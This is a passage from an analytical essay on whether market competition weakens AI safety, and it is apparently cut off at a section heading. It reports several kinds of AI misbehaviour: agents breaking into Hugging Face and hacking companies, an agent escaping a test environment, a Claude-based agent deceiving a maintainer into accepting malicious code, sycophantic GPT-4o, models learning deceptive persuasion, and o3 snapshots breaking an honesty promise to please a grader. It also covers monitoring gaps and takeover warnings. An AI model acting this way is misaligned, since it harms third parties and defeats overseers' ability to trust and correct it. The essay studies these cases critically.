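Rinehart's best answer is that audits make hidden faults visible. An automated auditor can put a model through thousands of situations that no single customer would meet, and if companies publish the scores, buyers can compare them. This would help with rare faults, but less with a model that behaves well because it recognises the test. Leike reports that Anthropic found and removed training data that had made Opus 4.5 much more aware of being tested. Afterwards the model was less aware of tests and also less misaligned, so he thinks test awareness explains little of Anthropic's progress. He says he can't speak for other companies' models.

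Competing on a score also encourages companies to improve the score itself. Redwood Research found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 much less well aligned than Anthropic's reports had led it to expect. Redwood thinks that its unusual use of the models explains part of the difference, and that Anthropic may have tuned the models too closely to Anthropic's own tests. Commercial incentives to understate problems are another possible reason. Leike accepts that the audits are very imperfect and writes that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models do. Customers usually can too, and they would lose that ability at about the same time as researchers.

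### Harm to people who are not customers

Even a fault that everyone can see may cost the developer little if it harms someone other than the user. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Companies have less reason to invest in safety when harm is spread thinly over many people, appears years later or is hard to trace to its source. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, which was not the company using them.

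Bengio and colleagues give the example of a system that helps someone make sexual images of another person without that person's consent. The victim suffers psychological and social harm, while the customer gets what he asked for and has no reason to complain. If the developer meant the system to refuse such requests, it is misaligned in the narrow sense. The market may still reward this fault, because customers pay for a model that does what they want, whether or not the developer intended it.

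AI companies sometimes restrain themselves when no law requires it. In 2025 twelve of them published or updated documents explaining how they planned to manage the risks of more capable models, and several leading developers have adopted common safety measures. People who trust the market could take this as evidence that a reputation for safety is worth having. But Bengio and colleagues find only limited evidence that voluntary measures work in the long term. Companies report few incidents, and outsiders can't easily check how consistently they follow their own plans. The limited evidence doesn't show that the measures fail, since many are only a few years old, but nobody can yet point to a long record of companies keeping such promises when doing so was expensive.

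*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more critical, concluding that developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods, and that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives to use them. If customers were already paying enough for alignment, we would expect companies to have used more of the existing methods. However, some of those incidents may look preventable only in hindsight, and a sensible company would not spend unlimited money to prevent a minor one.

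## Whether competition has reduced safety work

The Singapore Consensus concludes that developers could have prevented many incidents with methods they already had. One possible explanation for why they didn't is that competition with a rival left them in a hurry, so they checked their models less. Showing this for a particular company requires evidence that it cut back on safety work and that it did so because of competition. Both are hard for outsiders to establish, because companies rarely publish how long they test a model, and managers who drop a test have little reason to announce it. Most of what outsiders know comes from leaks and companies' published safety policies.

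### Testing times at OpenAI

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for testing a new model's safety from months to days. Its sources, unnamed people who knew the process, blamed pressure to release models quickly and keep ahead of rivals. OpenAI instead said that automation had made its testing more efficient.

Both explanations could be right. A program can run tests overnight that would take people weeks, so a shorter testing period can still include as many tests. But automation helps most with questions someone has already thought of. Repeating the coin game a million times would reveal nothing unless someone thought to move the coin. So the reports are fair evidence that testing got shorter, but weaker evidence that it got worse.

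Shortly afterwards, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing the most serious risks from its models. The new version combines automated tests with in-depth reviews, according to the technology news site The Decoder. It also allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that this clause drew criticism.

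OpenAI attached four conditions to any adjustment. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce publicly that it was adjusting, and judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably meaning more protective than the rival's.

Taken literally, the last condition prevents two companies from repeatedly lowering their safeguards in response to each other without limit. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards rate 80 out of 100 and a rival releases a dangerous system with safeguards rated 40. OpenAI could drop to 41. The rival could not then use a clause like OpenAI's to go lower, because OpenAI would still be the more careful of the two. But OpenAI would have given up almost half of its protection. A rival with no such policy could also cut its safeguards again, giving OpenAI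 a reason to follow.

The clause allows OpenAI to cut safeguards but doesn't show that it has. It does show that the company was planning for the situation in step 3 of the bridging argument, in which one developer cuts back on safety because another has. OpenAI has since published a separate document on how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, which says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The promise to announce any adjustment matters most for judging the effect of competition, because an announcement would put the reason for a cut on record.

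### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic has named competition as the reason for withdrawing a safety promise. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, set out capability levels and the protections each would require. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy think tank GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

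Anthropic replaced that commitment on 24 February 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to "a collective action problem". Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The company therefore now separates the measures it will take regardless of its rivals from those it thinks the whole industry should take. It writes that it "cannot commit" to following the industry-wide list on its own.

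Anthropic's own account is close to step 3, but the company gave up a promise about the future. It kept its existing protections against its models helping people make chemical and biological weapons, and it added public reports on its models' risks every three to six months. It also concedes that the situation it fears, in which a careful company pauses while careless ones go ahead, has not yet arisen.

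Competition was also only part of the reason for the new policy. Anthropic (2026) writes in its announcement that its capability levels were much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. Anthropic also blames a political climate hostile to regulation.

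Some of the protections may have been impossible for one company to provide, even without time pressure. Anthropic cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged that meeting its highest standard for protecting a model from theft was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. A developer with no rivals would face the same difficulty and, under the old policy, would have had to stop and wait, perhaps for years. The policy change took both this technical problem, which made waiting necessary, and the presence of rivals, which made waiting look pointless to Anthropic.

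Under the new policy, Anthropic will still delay in two cases. If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If all its competitors with such models can make that argument, it will match them, delaying if necessary. Neither commitment applies to a close race against a careless rival, which is also where the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model takes the fewest precautions.

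Anthropic partly filled this gap in April by clarifying that it might also pause in other circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, says that the company "would strongly consider" a pause to make its models safer even in cases the commitments don't cover. According to a page Anthropic updated on 2 December, this version is still current. The statement is weaker than a promise to pause, but it leaves the company free to be more careful than its rivals.

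Companies can loosen safety policies for reasons other than competition. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had pushed teams to test often instead of thoroughly. In May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more capable models to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. It said that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. Anthropic put the safeguards for those models into effect the same month. The timing alone does not show whether competition influenced the change, though it may raise the suspicion that the company weakened the standard in order to meet it.

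The policy also made the industry more careful in some ways. Anthropic reports that it built better filters against requests for help with weapons because its own rules required them. Companies can also copy one another's precautions, as they do products, and Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

### Dismissals and resignations

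On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers for breaking its rules on sensitive information. The three reject this explanation and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety, the Associated Press reported. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

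Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Anthropic's Evan Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but judged the company's current models to be low-risk. Digital Market Reports reported in October that David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI responded that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

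These disputes are weak evidence that competition has reduced safety work. OpenAI did not mention rivals in explaining the dismissals, and a company without rivals could still put its interests ahead of safety. The departures don't show how much safety work either company now does, which also depends on whom it hires. In October, Yoshua Bengio urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading companies. If many take his advice, safety teams could shrink even at a company that has not cut their funding.

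### Checks inside the companies

A company can test a model thoroughly before release and still take risks by using it internally before then. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters in September that models used inside AI companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports Chan's view that the tests companies publish may not reflect how they actually use their models. In October, METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of the AI agents it uses internally.

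Recent incidents support Chan's concern. Anthropic said its models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off in the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing.

Testers have a reason other than haste to switch safeguards off. They want to find out the most a model can do, and they learn little about whether it could attack a computer if it refuses to try. This reason doesn't excuse the monitoring failure as easily, because monitoring a model doesn't stop it from showing what it can do. Neither company blamed competition for these failures, and Chan did not tie his criticism to a particular incident.

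However, OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model activity being watched. The company therefore has to choose, at least at the margin, between watching its models and running more of them, which is good evidence for step 2. It did choose to monitor more, with a system intended to raise an alert within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, but it introduced that system only after the attack on another company.

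### Pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI also slowed its training. On 18 August 2026 it said that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scores, for two weeks on the latest models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold while smaller ones continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company also moved resources towards safety. As reasons, OpenAI cited the break-in and tests suggesting that its coming model Astra might have "critical" cyberattack abilities, a level at which its policy requires stronger protections.

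OpenAI paused at an awkward time for its business. 刘 (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relayed reports that OpenAI's investors were disappointed. Its revenue had grown 18% from the first quarter to the second, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion. That OpenAI paused anyway suggests that companies don't always cut safety when they fall behind.

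It is unclear how much the pause set OpenAI back. Sam Altman said the company still expected to release new models soon and that the pause would affect later ones. OpenAI released Astra in early September. Outsiders also could not verify the reason for the pause. Some online commentators suspected marketing, and one wondered whether AI companies would start citing safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. OpenAI paused training again in September after another of its agents escaped a test environment, so it seems to have paused more in response to problems than to prevent them.

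Anthropic described its restraint as a precaution. On 30 November, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. He said no security incident had prompted the delay (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). The company had also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). After training a model that advanced the state of the art, it would wait 14 days before using that model in research to make later ones more capable.

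Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead and its nearest rival kept working, the delay would use up almost half of its lead. That would be a real sacrifice, but the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model is also more careful when its lead is bigger, so a delay by a company that is ahead does not show that competition has no effect on safety.

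In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom and make the risks of AI more acute. He also claimed that Anthropic had tried to put "prudence over profit". Dave Karpf, a longtime critic of technology executives' manifestos, agreed with him about the race but pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning it when Amodei proposed that everyone slow down. A leader has less to lose from a general slowdown than a company trying to catch up.

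*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top" that works against the race to the bottom. When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, competition for staff can increase safety work even while competition for customers reduces it. His evidence is his own experience as head of Anthropic, which benefits from the story, and he does not say how often rivals changed their practices.

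In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing against its own interests, but writes that at other times it does not, and that circumstances sometimes leave it no choice. He also argues that Anthropic pulls its rivals into two races, one towards safer practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks this is a bad trade because the safest practices available are still far from adequate.

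### Assessors inside the companies

Outsiders may soon see more of what happens inside the companies. Anthropic announced in October that it had given six METR staff access similar to its employees', and Amodei wants the law to require such arrangements. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions in METR's reports but cannot veto the reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organisations publish independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

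These arrangements add checks when competition is supposed to be removing them, and they require the companies to give up some secrecy. But they began only after a summer of incidents, and each company agreed to the terms itself. A company that invites assessors in when it is doing well could give them less access when it is under pressure. The first real test will come when a report gives a company reason to delay a model while a rival is about to release one.

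### An experiment with paired players

Researchers can't tell from company records what a developer would have done without a rival. Experiments give them more control, though the players are not running AI companies. For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had 338 people play a race game in pairs. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, or unsafe development, which moved them forward 1.5 steps. A race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round, so it lasted nine rounds on average.

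Unsafe development also earned more points in each round. A player earned 2.4 points for an unsafe choice if the opponent chose safety, and 2.0 if both were unsafe. A safe choice earned 1.0 if the opponent also chose safety, and 0.6 otherwise. Whoever was ahead at the end won another 100 points, which players split if they tied. But the winner then risked a setback that would wipe out all their points. The chance of this rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

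The payoffs below follow from these rules for a race of nine rounds.

| A player's expected points | 10% maximum | 60% maximum | 90% maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once, against an opponent who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always unsafe, against an opponent who is always safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |

In this game, one unsafe choice is enough to beat an opponent who is always safe, and it is well worth making even when the maximum risk is 90%. If both players keep making unsafe choices at that maximum, they end up with 7 points each instead of 59. At a maximum of 10%, though, two reckless players do slightly better than two careful ones, so caution isn't always in the players' interest.

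Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that players would be more careful at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A player's general willingness to take risks also did not predict unsafe choices. Players often chose unsafe development in all three groups, perhaps partly because the first unsafe choice is so rewarding at every level of risk.

Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions, and the clearest was imitation. When two players were level, the odds that a player who had just played safe would switch to unsafe play were between 80% and 90% higher if the opponent had just played unsafe. This result held up well across their statistical models and supports the idea that one developer's corner-cutting encourages another's.

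The effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much less certain. When both players had just been safe, each step that a player was ahead reduced their odds of an unsafe choice by about 26% in one model and 21% in another. Only the first result was below the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance, and only just (p = 0.048, compared with 0.113 for the second). For players who had just made an unsafe choice, the pattern disappeared or reversed. Domingos and Han present all of this as exploratory, and because they looked for the pattern after their predictions had failed, it needs a new experiment to confirm it.

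The rules also give players who are behind an extra reason to be unsafe. Only a winner can suffer a setback, so a player who is certain to lose can choose unsafe development and gain an extra 1.4 points a round without risk. That choice is sensible under the rules and doesn't require any fear of falling behind. An AI company in second place does face a risk, because its model can do harm even if the company never takes the lead.

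The game cannot show how much competition adds to the risk, because every pair competed under the same rules and only the maximum risk changed. Domingos and Han would have needed a comparison group of people developing alone, with the same payoffs for speed but no opponent. The setback also fell only on the player who caused it, whereas in the bridging argument outsiders bear much of the harm. That difference should make a selfish player even less careful, though it might make a conscientious one more careful.

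### Language models as players

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same game and extended it to races with up to five players. The models had no common strategy. Two models that chose unsafe development about equally often could react quite differently to an opponent's choices or to falling behind. In the larger races, the link between a model's position and its choices depended on the model and on how the researchers had described the executive it was playing, such as whether that person believed rival firms do better through mutual restraint.

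Pham and colleagues also doubt that the models always understood the game. Before interpreting any choices, they tested whether each model could recall the rules, keep track of the race and work out payoffs. Some remembered the rules well but lost track of the score or miscalculated their expected payoffs. Giving a model the correct arithmetic, or just changing the labels for its answers, could change its later choices even though the game was the same. If a model switches from safe to unsafe when the labels change, its choices are weak evidence of how competition affects anyone's judgement.

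Unsafe choices did not steadily rise or fall as the number of players grew. Even a clear trend would have been hard to interpret, because adding players also lowers everyone's earnings, so comparing two players with five would mix the effect of lower earnings with the effect of competition. Under the rules for larger groups, two careful companies earn 1 point each per round, but five careful companies lose 0.2 points each. Five reckless companies still earn 0.8 points each.

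### Biologists racing for credit

The best evidence that racing lowers the quality of real work comes from outside AI. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein's *Race to the Bottom* (2025) studies structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. The first team to publish a structure gets most of the credit, so a team that spends longer perfecting its work risks losing that credit. The teams are competing for recognition and the careers that depend on it, not directly for profit.

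Hill and Stein could measure quality because biologists deposit protein structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, along with objective measures of each one's quality. They estimated how important each project looked before anyone had finished it. Projects that looked more important attracted more competitors, and the teams working on them finished sooner and produced lower-quality structures.

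Hill and Stein tested whether quality dropped only because promising proteins are harder to study. They looked at scientists whose jobs made them less dependent on publishing first. If the proteins were the only cause, these scientists' work should have suffered just as much. Its quality dropped less, which suggests that racing caused at least part of the drop.

This study is good evidence that rivalry can lower standards without any profit motive. It also makes it more plausible that competition leads AI developers to check their work less, since the biologists spent less time improving work that was already good enough to publish, and a hurried developer would be tempted to cut the same thing. But a poor protein structure is less serious than a misaligned AI system, and other biologists can correct it later. The race also had the benefit of making the structures available sooner. The biologists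 had no customers who might leave after a bad result, so the study doesn't show whether a market would have restrained them.

### A developer that does not race

AI has no group of developers comparable to Hill and Stein's less hurried scientists. A fair comparison would need developers that build equally capable systems with similar staff and equipment but face no close rivals. The companies with the most capable models all compete with one another, and a university or small nonprofit that doesn't compete with them builds much weaker systems, which need different tests. If its safety work looks more thorough, that could be because it has less to check.

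Comparing one company with itself over time might work better. If competition shortens testing, a company should test for longer when it is well ahead and for less time when a rival is about to release a model. Checking this would require the dates on which the company finished training each model, started and ended its tests, and released it, along with a record of which work had been automated. Sudden changes in a rival's plans would be especially useful. If a rival postponed a model for an unrelated reason, such as a chip shortage, and the company then tested its own model for longer, it would be hard to explain the extra testing by anything other than competition.

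Counting known cases of safety cuts and of restraint doesn't reliably show whether competition has reduced safety work, because the two become public in different ways. Companies announce their pauses, but shortened tests usually become known only through leaks. The count may also miss companies that quietly drop a test, or that quietly postpone a model because an engineer is uneasy about it.

Even good records of testing time would not show whether a longer test would have found the faults that mattered. For faults that have caused incidents, researchers could give the pre-release version of the model to testers who don't know what went wrong, and time how long they take to find the fault. If most testers find it within the weeks that the company cut from testing, haste was probably to blame. If they still can't find it after six months, ending the race would have made little difference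 to that fault. The assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to try this, provided the companies give them the old models and let them publish the results.

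## Whether commercial training goals make models misaligned

Commercial goals could make a model misaligned if developers train it on a score that tracks revenue and it learns behaviour they did not want. Longer testing might catch the behaviour but would not remove its cause. Evidence that this has happened has to connect the behaviour to the score, and the score to revenue. The best-documented case is an update to ChatGPT in April 2025.

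### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had released five major updates in a year to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The company trains each update on several scores at once, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The scores measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's written account of how its models should behave.

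For the April update, OpenAI added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. The same update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it separately, but the company thinks that together they weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

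A change in weights can reverse what training favours. Suppose the main score gives an honest answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while users give the honest answer 5 and the flattering one 9. If user ratings make up 10% of the total, the honest answer wins by 7.7 to 6.3. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer wins by 7.2 to 6.8. (These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights.)

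The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and some were worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery for a while, but it didn't require models to be tested for it before release. The company released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' misgivings.

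OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, fuelled their anger, confirmed their doubts and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

In a statement on 29 April, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Three days later, in a longer explanation, it called the release "the wrong call". The company promised to test for flattery before future releases, and to treat doubts about a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release even when its metrics looked good.

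GPT-4o's flattery was misalignment in the narrow sense, since the Model Spec explicitly discouraged it and OpenAI withdrew an update that users had liked in trials. The link to profit is less certain. OpenAI said it wanted to take better account of user feedback, and a charity running a chatbot might add feedback buttons for the same reason. A company that depends on subscriptions has a stronger reason to care whether users are pleased, but nobody has shown that revenue was the deciding factor.

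No one has shown how much the new score contributed. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its account an early assessment. It could find out by retraining the model without the thumbs-up data and comparing the results.

OpenAI also checked the update poorly, and more time would not necessarily have fixed this. Its trial with users measured thumbs-up ratings and which answers people preferred, which is close to what the new score had rewarded in training, so a model that had learned to win approval would do well. A longer trial of the same kind might only have made OpenAI more confident about releasing the update. The expert testers noticed something because they were judging the model differently.

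### Models trained to win customers and votes

El and Zou (2025) tested the effect of audience approval in *Moloch's Bargain*. The title alludes to an essay by Scott Alexander in which Moloch, an ancient god, stands for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They trained two small language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, to write sales pitches for electronic goods, campaign statements for political candidates, and social media posts about news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

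Training worked like this:

1. The model wrote two versions of a message from the same product description, biography or article.
2. Another AI model, playing 20 different people, read both versions, commented on them and chose one.
3. El and Zou trained the model to write more like the version that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments.

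They then tested the models on 1,024 new products, candidates or stories for each task, and had GPT-4o look for harmful content. People checked a sample of its judgements. The figures below are for models trained with the second method.

| Messages per 100 with this fault | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresents the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
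| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encourages harmful behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Nine of the ten rates went up, and the gains in popularity were modest. The audience preferred the trained model's message over the untrained model's in 50.5% to 57.5% of comparisons, depending on the task and the model. Some of the false claims were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, a detail that wasn't in the product description, and another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80.

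The percentages that El and Zou emphasise exaggerate the effect. They report 188.6% more disinformation on social media, which is Qwen's rise from 1.7 to 4.8 posts in every 100. Their summary also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but those figures come from versions of Llama trained by different methods. The version that gained 6.3 percentage points became only 5.7% more deceptive. Populist rhetoric, the most common fault in the table, is not necessarily dishonest.

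Deception also can't explain most of what the models gained. After training, Llama's sales pitches won 55.9% of comparisons, a gain of 5.9 points, while the share that misrepresented the product rose by 0.3 points. Even if every extra deceptive pitch won, they would account for only about a twentieth of the gain. For Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives at most about 40%. So the models mostly became more persuasive without telling detectable lies, and a company could probably screen out the lies and keep most of the sales. But the training didn't penalize lying, because the simulated customers saw only the pitches and couldn't tell whether the watch case was really silicone.

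Qwen's results in the sales task raise a different doubt. With the simpler training method, its pitches became hardly any more popular, winning 50.1% of comparisons, but the share with misrepresentations rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. If the models learned to deceive because it won customers, we would expect less change in a model that gained almost none. Perhaps training a model on its own writing makes it less accurate, whatever the audience prefers. Comparing these models with one trained on randomly chosen pitches would help distinguish the two explanations.

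*Moloch's Bargain* is better evidence about the profit motive than about competition between companies. During training, the audience chose between two drafts by the same model, so a monopolist could train on its customers' choices in the same way. It might do so less eagerly if its customers had no alternative, but the experiment doesn't test this.

El and Zou checked part of their result with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). This is close to the simulated figure, so the simulated customers seem to have been a reasonable stand-in. The check confirms that training made the pitches more appealing, but it doesn't show that training made them more deceptive.

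Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to 5.5%, and the researchers don't have an explanation. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* suggests one, since traits that accompanied a low reward became rarer in its simulated system. If Llama's invented details happened to make its posts less appealing, the same training that made false claims more common in Qwen would have made them rarer in Llama. On this explanation, training for popularity can make a model more or less honest, depending on what the audience likes.

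### Learning to please the grader

In most training for difficult work, such as programming, an automated grader scores the model's answers instead of customers, for instance by running its code. A model can learn to do the work well, or it can learn to figure out what the grader rewards and produce that. Researchers call the second habit reward-seeking. It's hard to detect because the two kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer intended.

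In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research developed a way to distinguish reward-seeking from trying to satisfy users. They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. The other copy learned the reverse. Both copies then wrote code. If each copy uses the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is reward-seeking.

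The researchers planted these beliefs through training because a capable model might disbelieve an odd claim in its instructions or recognise it as a test. They also tried the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had learned to please.

Researchers tested snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in a training run that aimed to make the model more capable and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task.

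| How often the model broke its promise | Early snapshot | Late snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| It believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | 40% | 87% |
| It believed the grader rewarded honesty | 24% | 9% |
| Difference | 16 points | 78 points |

The late snapshot was more honest than the earlier one when it believed that honesty would be rewarded, and much less honest when it believed the opposite. A company that tested it only in settings where it expected honesty to be rewarded would have concluded that training had improved it. Before the late snapshot had read any of the invented documents, it broke its promise about 87% of the time, so its behaviour changed because it came to believe that the grader rewarded honesty.

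The tendency to side with the grader also grew during training in tests of coding style, though the size of the increase varied by test. In an example the researchers picked for its clarity, a user asked for an odd number, but a note revealed that the grader rewarded even ones. The model gave an even number to satisfy the grader.

In a separate experiment, Højmark and colleagues studied copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, that had been trained to cheat on tests. These copies shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. This suggests that rewarding a model for one kind of cheating can strengthen a more general tendency to please whoever is grading it.

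These results have limits. The o3 snapshots are not the model OpenAI released, and safety training might have reduced the tendency. The experiments also cover programming and closely related tasks, where models get a lot of graded practice. But Højmark and colleagues give a good reason to doubt that ordinary safety training would remove reward-seeking. If developers penalise a model for breaking a promise, it may learn to value keeping promises, or it may learn only that this grader penalises breaking them.

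Højmark and colleagues expect further training to make models more likely to discover and rely on following the grader's preferences, because this general strategy scores well on many kinds of task.

A simplified example shows why varied training might favour a general strategy. Suppose a model gets 10,000 practice attempts. If all of them are on one task, a trick that works only on that task gets as much practice as the habit of working out what the grader rewards. If the developer divides the attempts evenly among 100 tasks, each task's trick gets only 100 attempts, while the general habit still gets 10,000.

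This is a problem for developers, because varied training is also the obvious fix for simpler faults. The agent in the coin game would probably have learned to collect coins if its trainers had kept moving the coin, because the wrong goal would then have scored badly. But a model that correctly guesses what each grader wants scores well however many tasks it practises.

A government laboratory with no customers or competitors would face the same problem if it trained a model with automated graders, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. Profit could still make the problem worse. A company that wants to sell one model for every kind of office work has a reason to train it on a wide range of tasks, and to do more of this training than it would for a research project. But that would give the company a commercial reason to build general-purpose models, not to want models that please their graders.

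### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback at OpenAI, draws a much more alarming conclusion from the same mechanism. He gave the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, shortly after joining the board of the OpenAI Foundation. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described human feedback as a temporary fix because it rewards a model for scoring well rather than for helping people. As models become more capable, they learn to game the grading.

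Christiano also said that models can tell when someone is testing them and already adjust their behaviour to what they think the evaluator is looking for (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). The late o3 snapshot may be an example of this, since its honesty depended largely on what it thought the grader wanted.

He told his audience that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years." He used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals would run the world, and that a person would be as helpless to stop them as to stop the US military. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as putting the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

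The experiments support the early part of this argument much better than the end. Højmark and colleagues show that training can make a model follow its grader against its developers' wishes. They don't show that such a model would try to seize power, though they mention that a reward-seeker might eventually try to take over the process that rewards it. To do that, a model would have to seek reward in situations very unlike its training and be able to defeat the people who could stop it. Christiano thinks such capabilities may be close. In an interview with Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at one in three if nobody slows down.

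His main example was a safety test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which an agent based on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code and invented a supporter to persuade a software project's maintainer to accept it. The agent treated the maintainer as an obstacle, but an agent that was only trying to finish its task might have done the same, so the incident doesn't show that it was trying to please a grader.

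Christiano thinks racing makes the danger worse, but he explains the danger itself by how training works, and that explanation would also apply to a developer with no investors. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was nearer 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them down much. He hopes governments will intervene, but said the risk would remain "exceptionally high" even if they did. He expects better graders to help for only the next few generations of models, and thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control.

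### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

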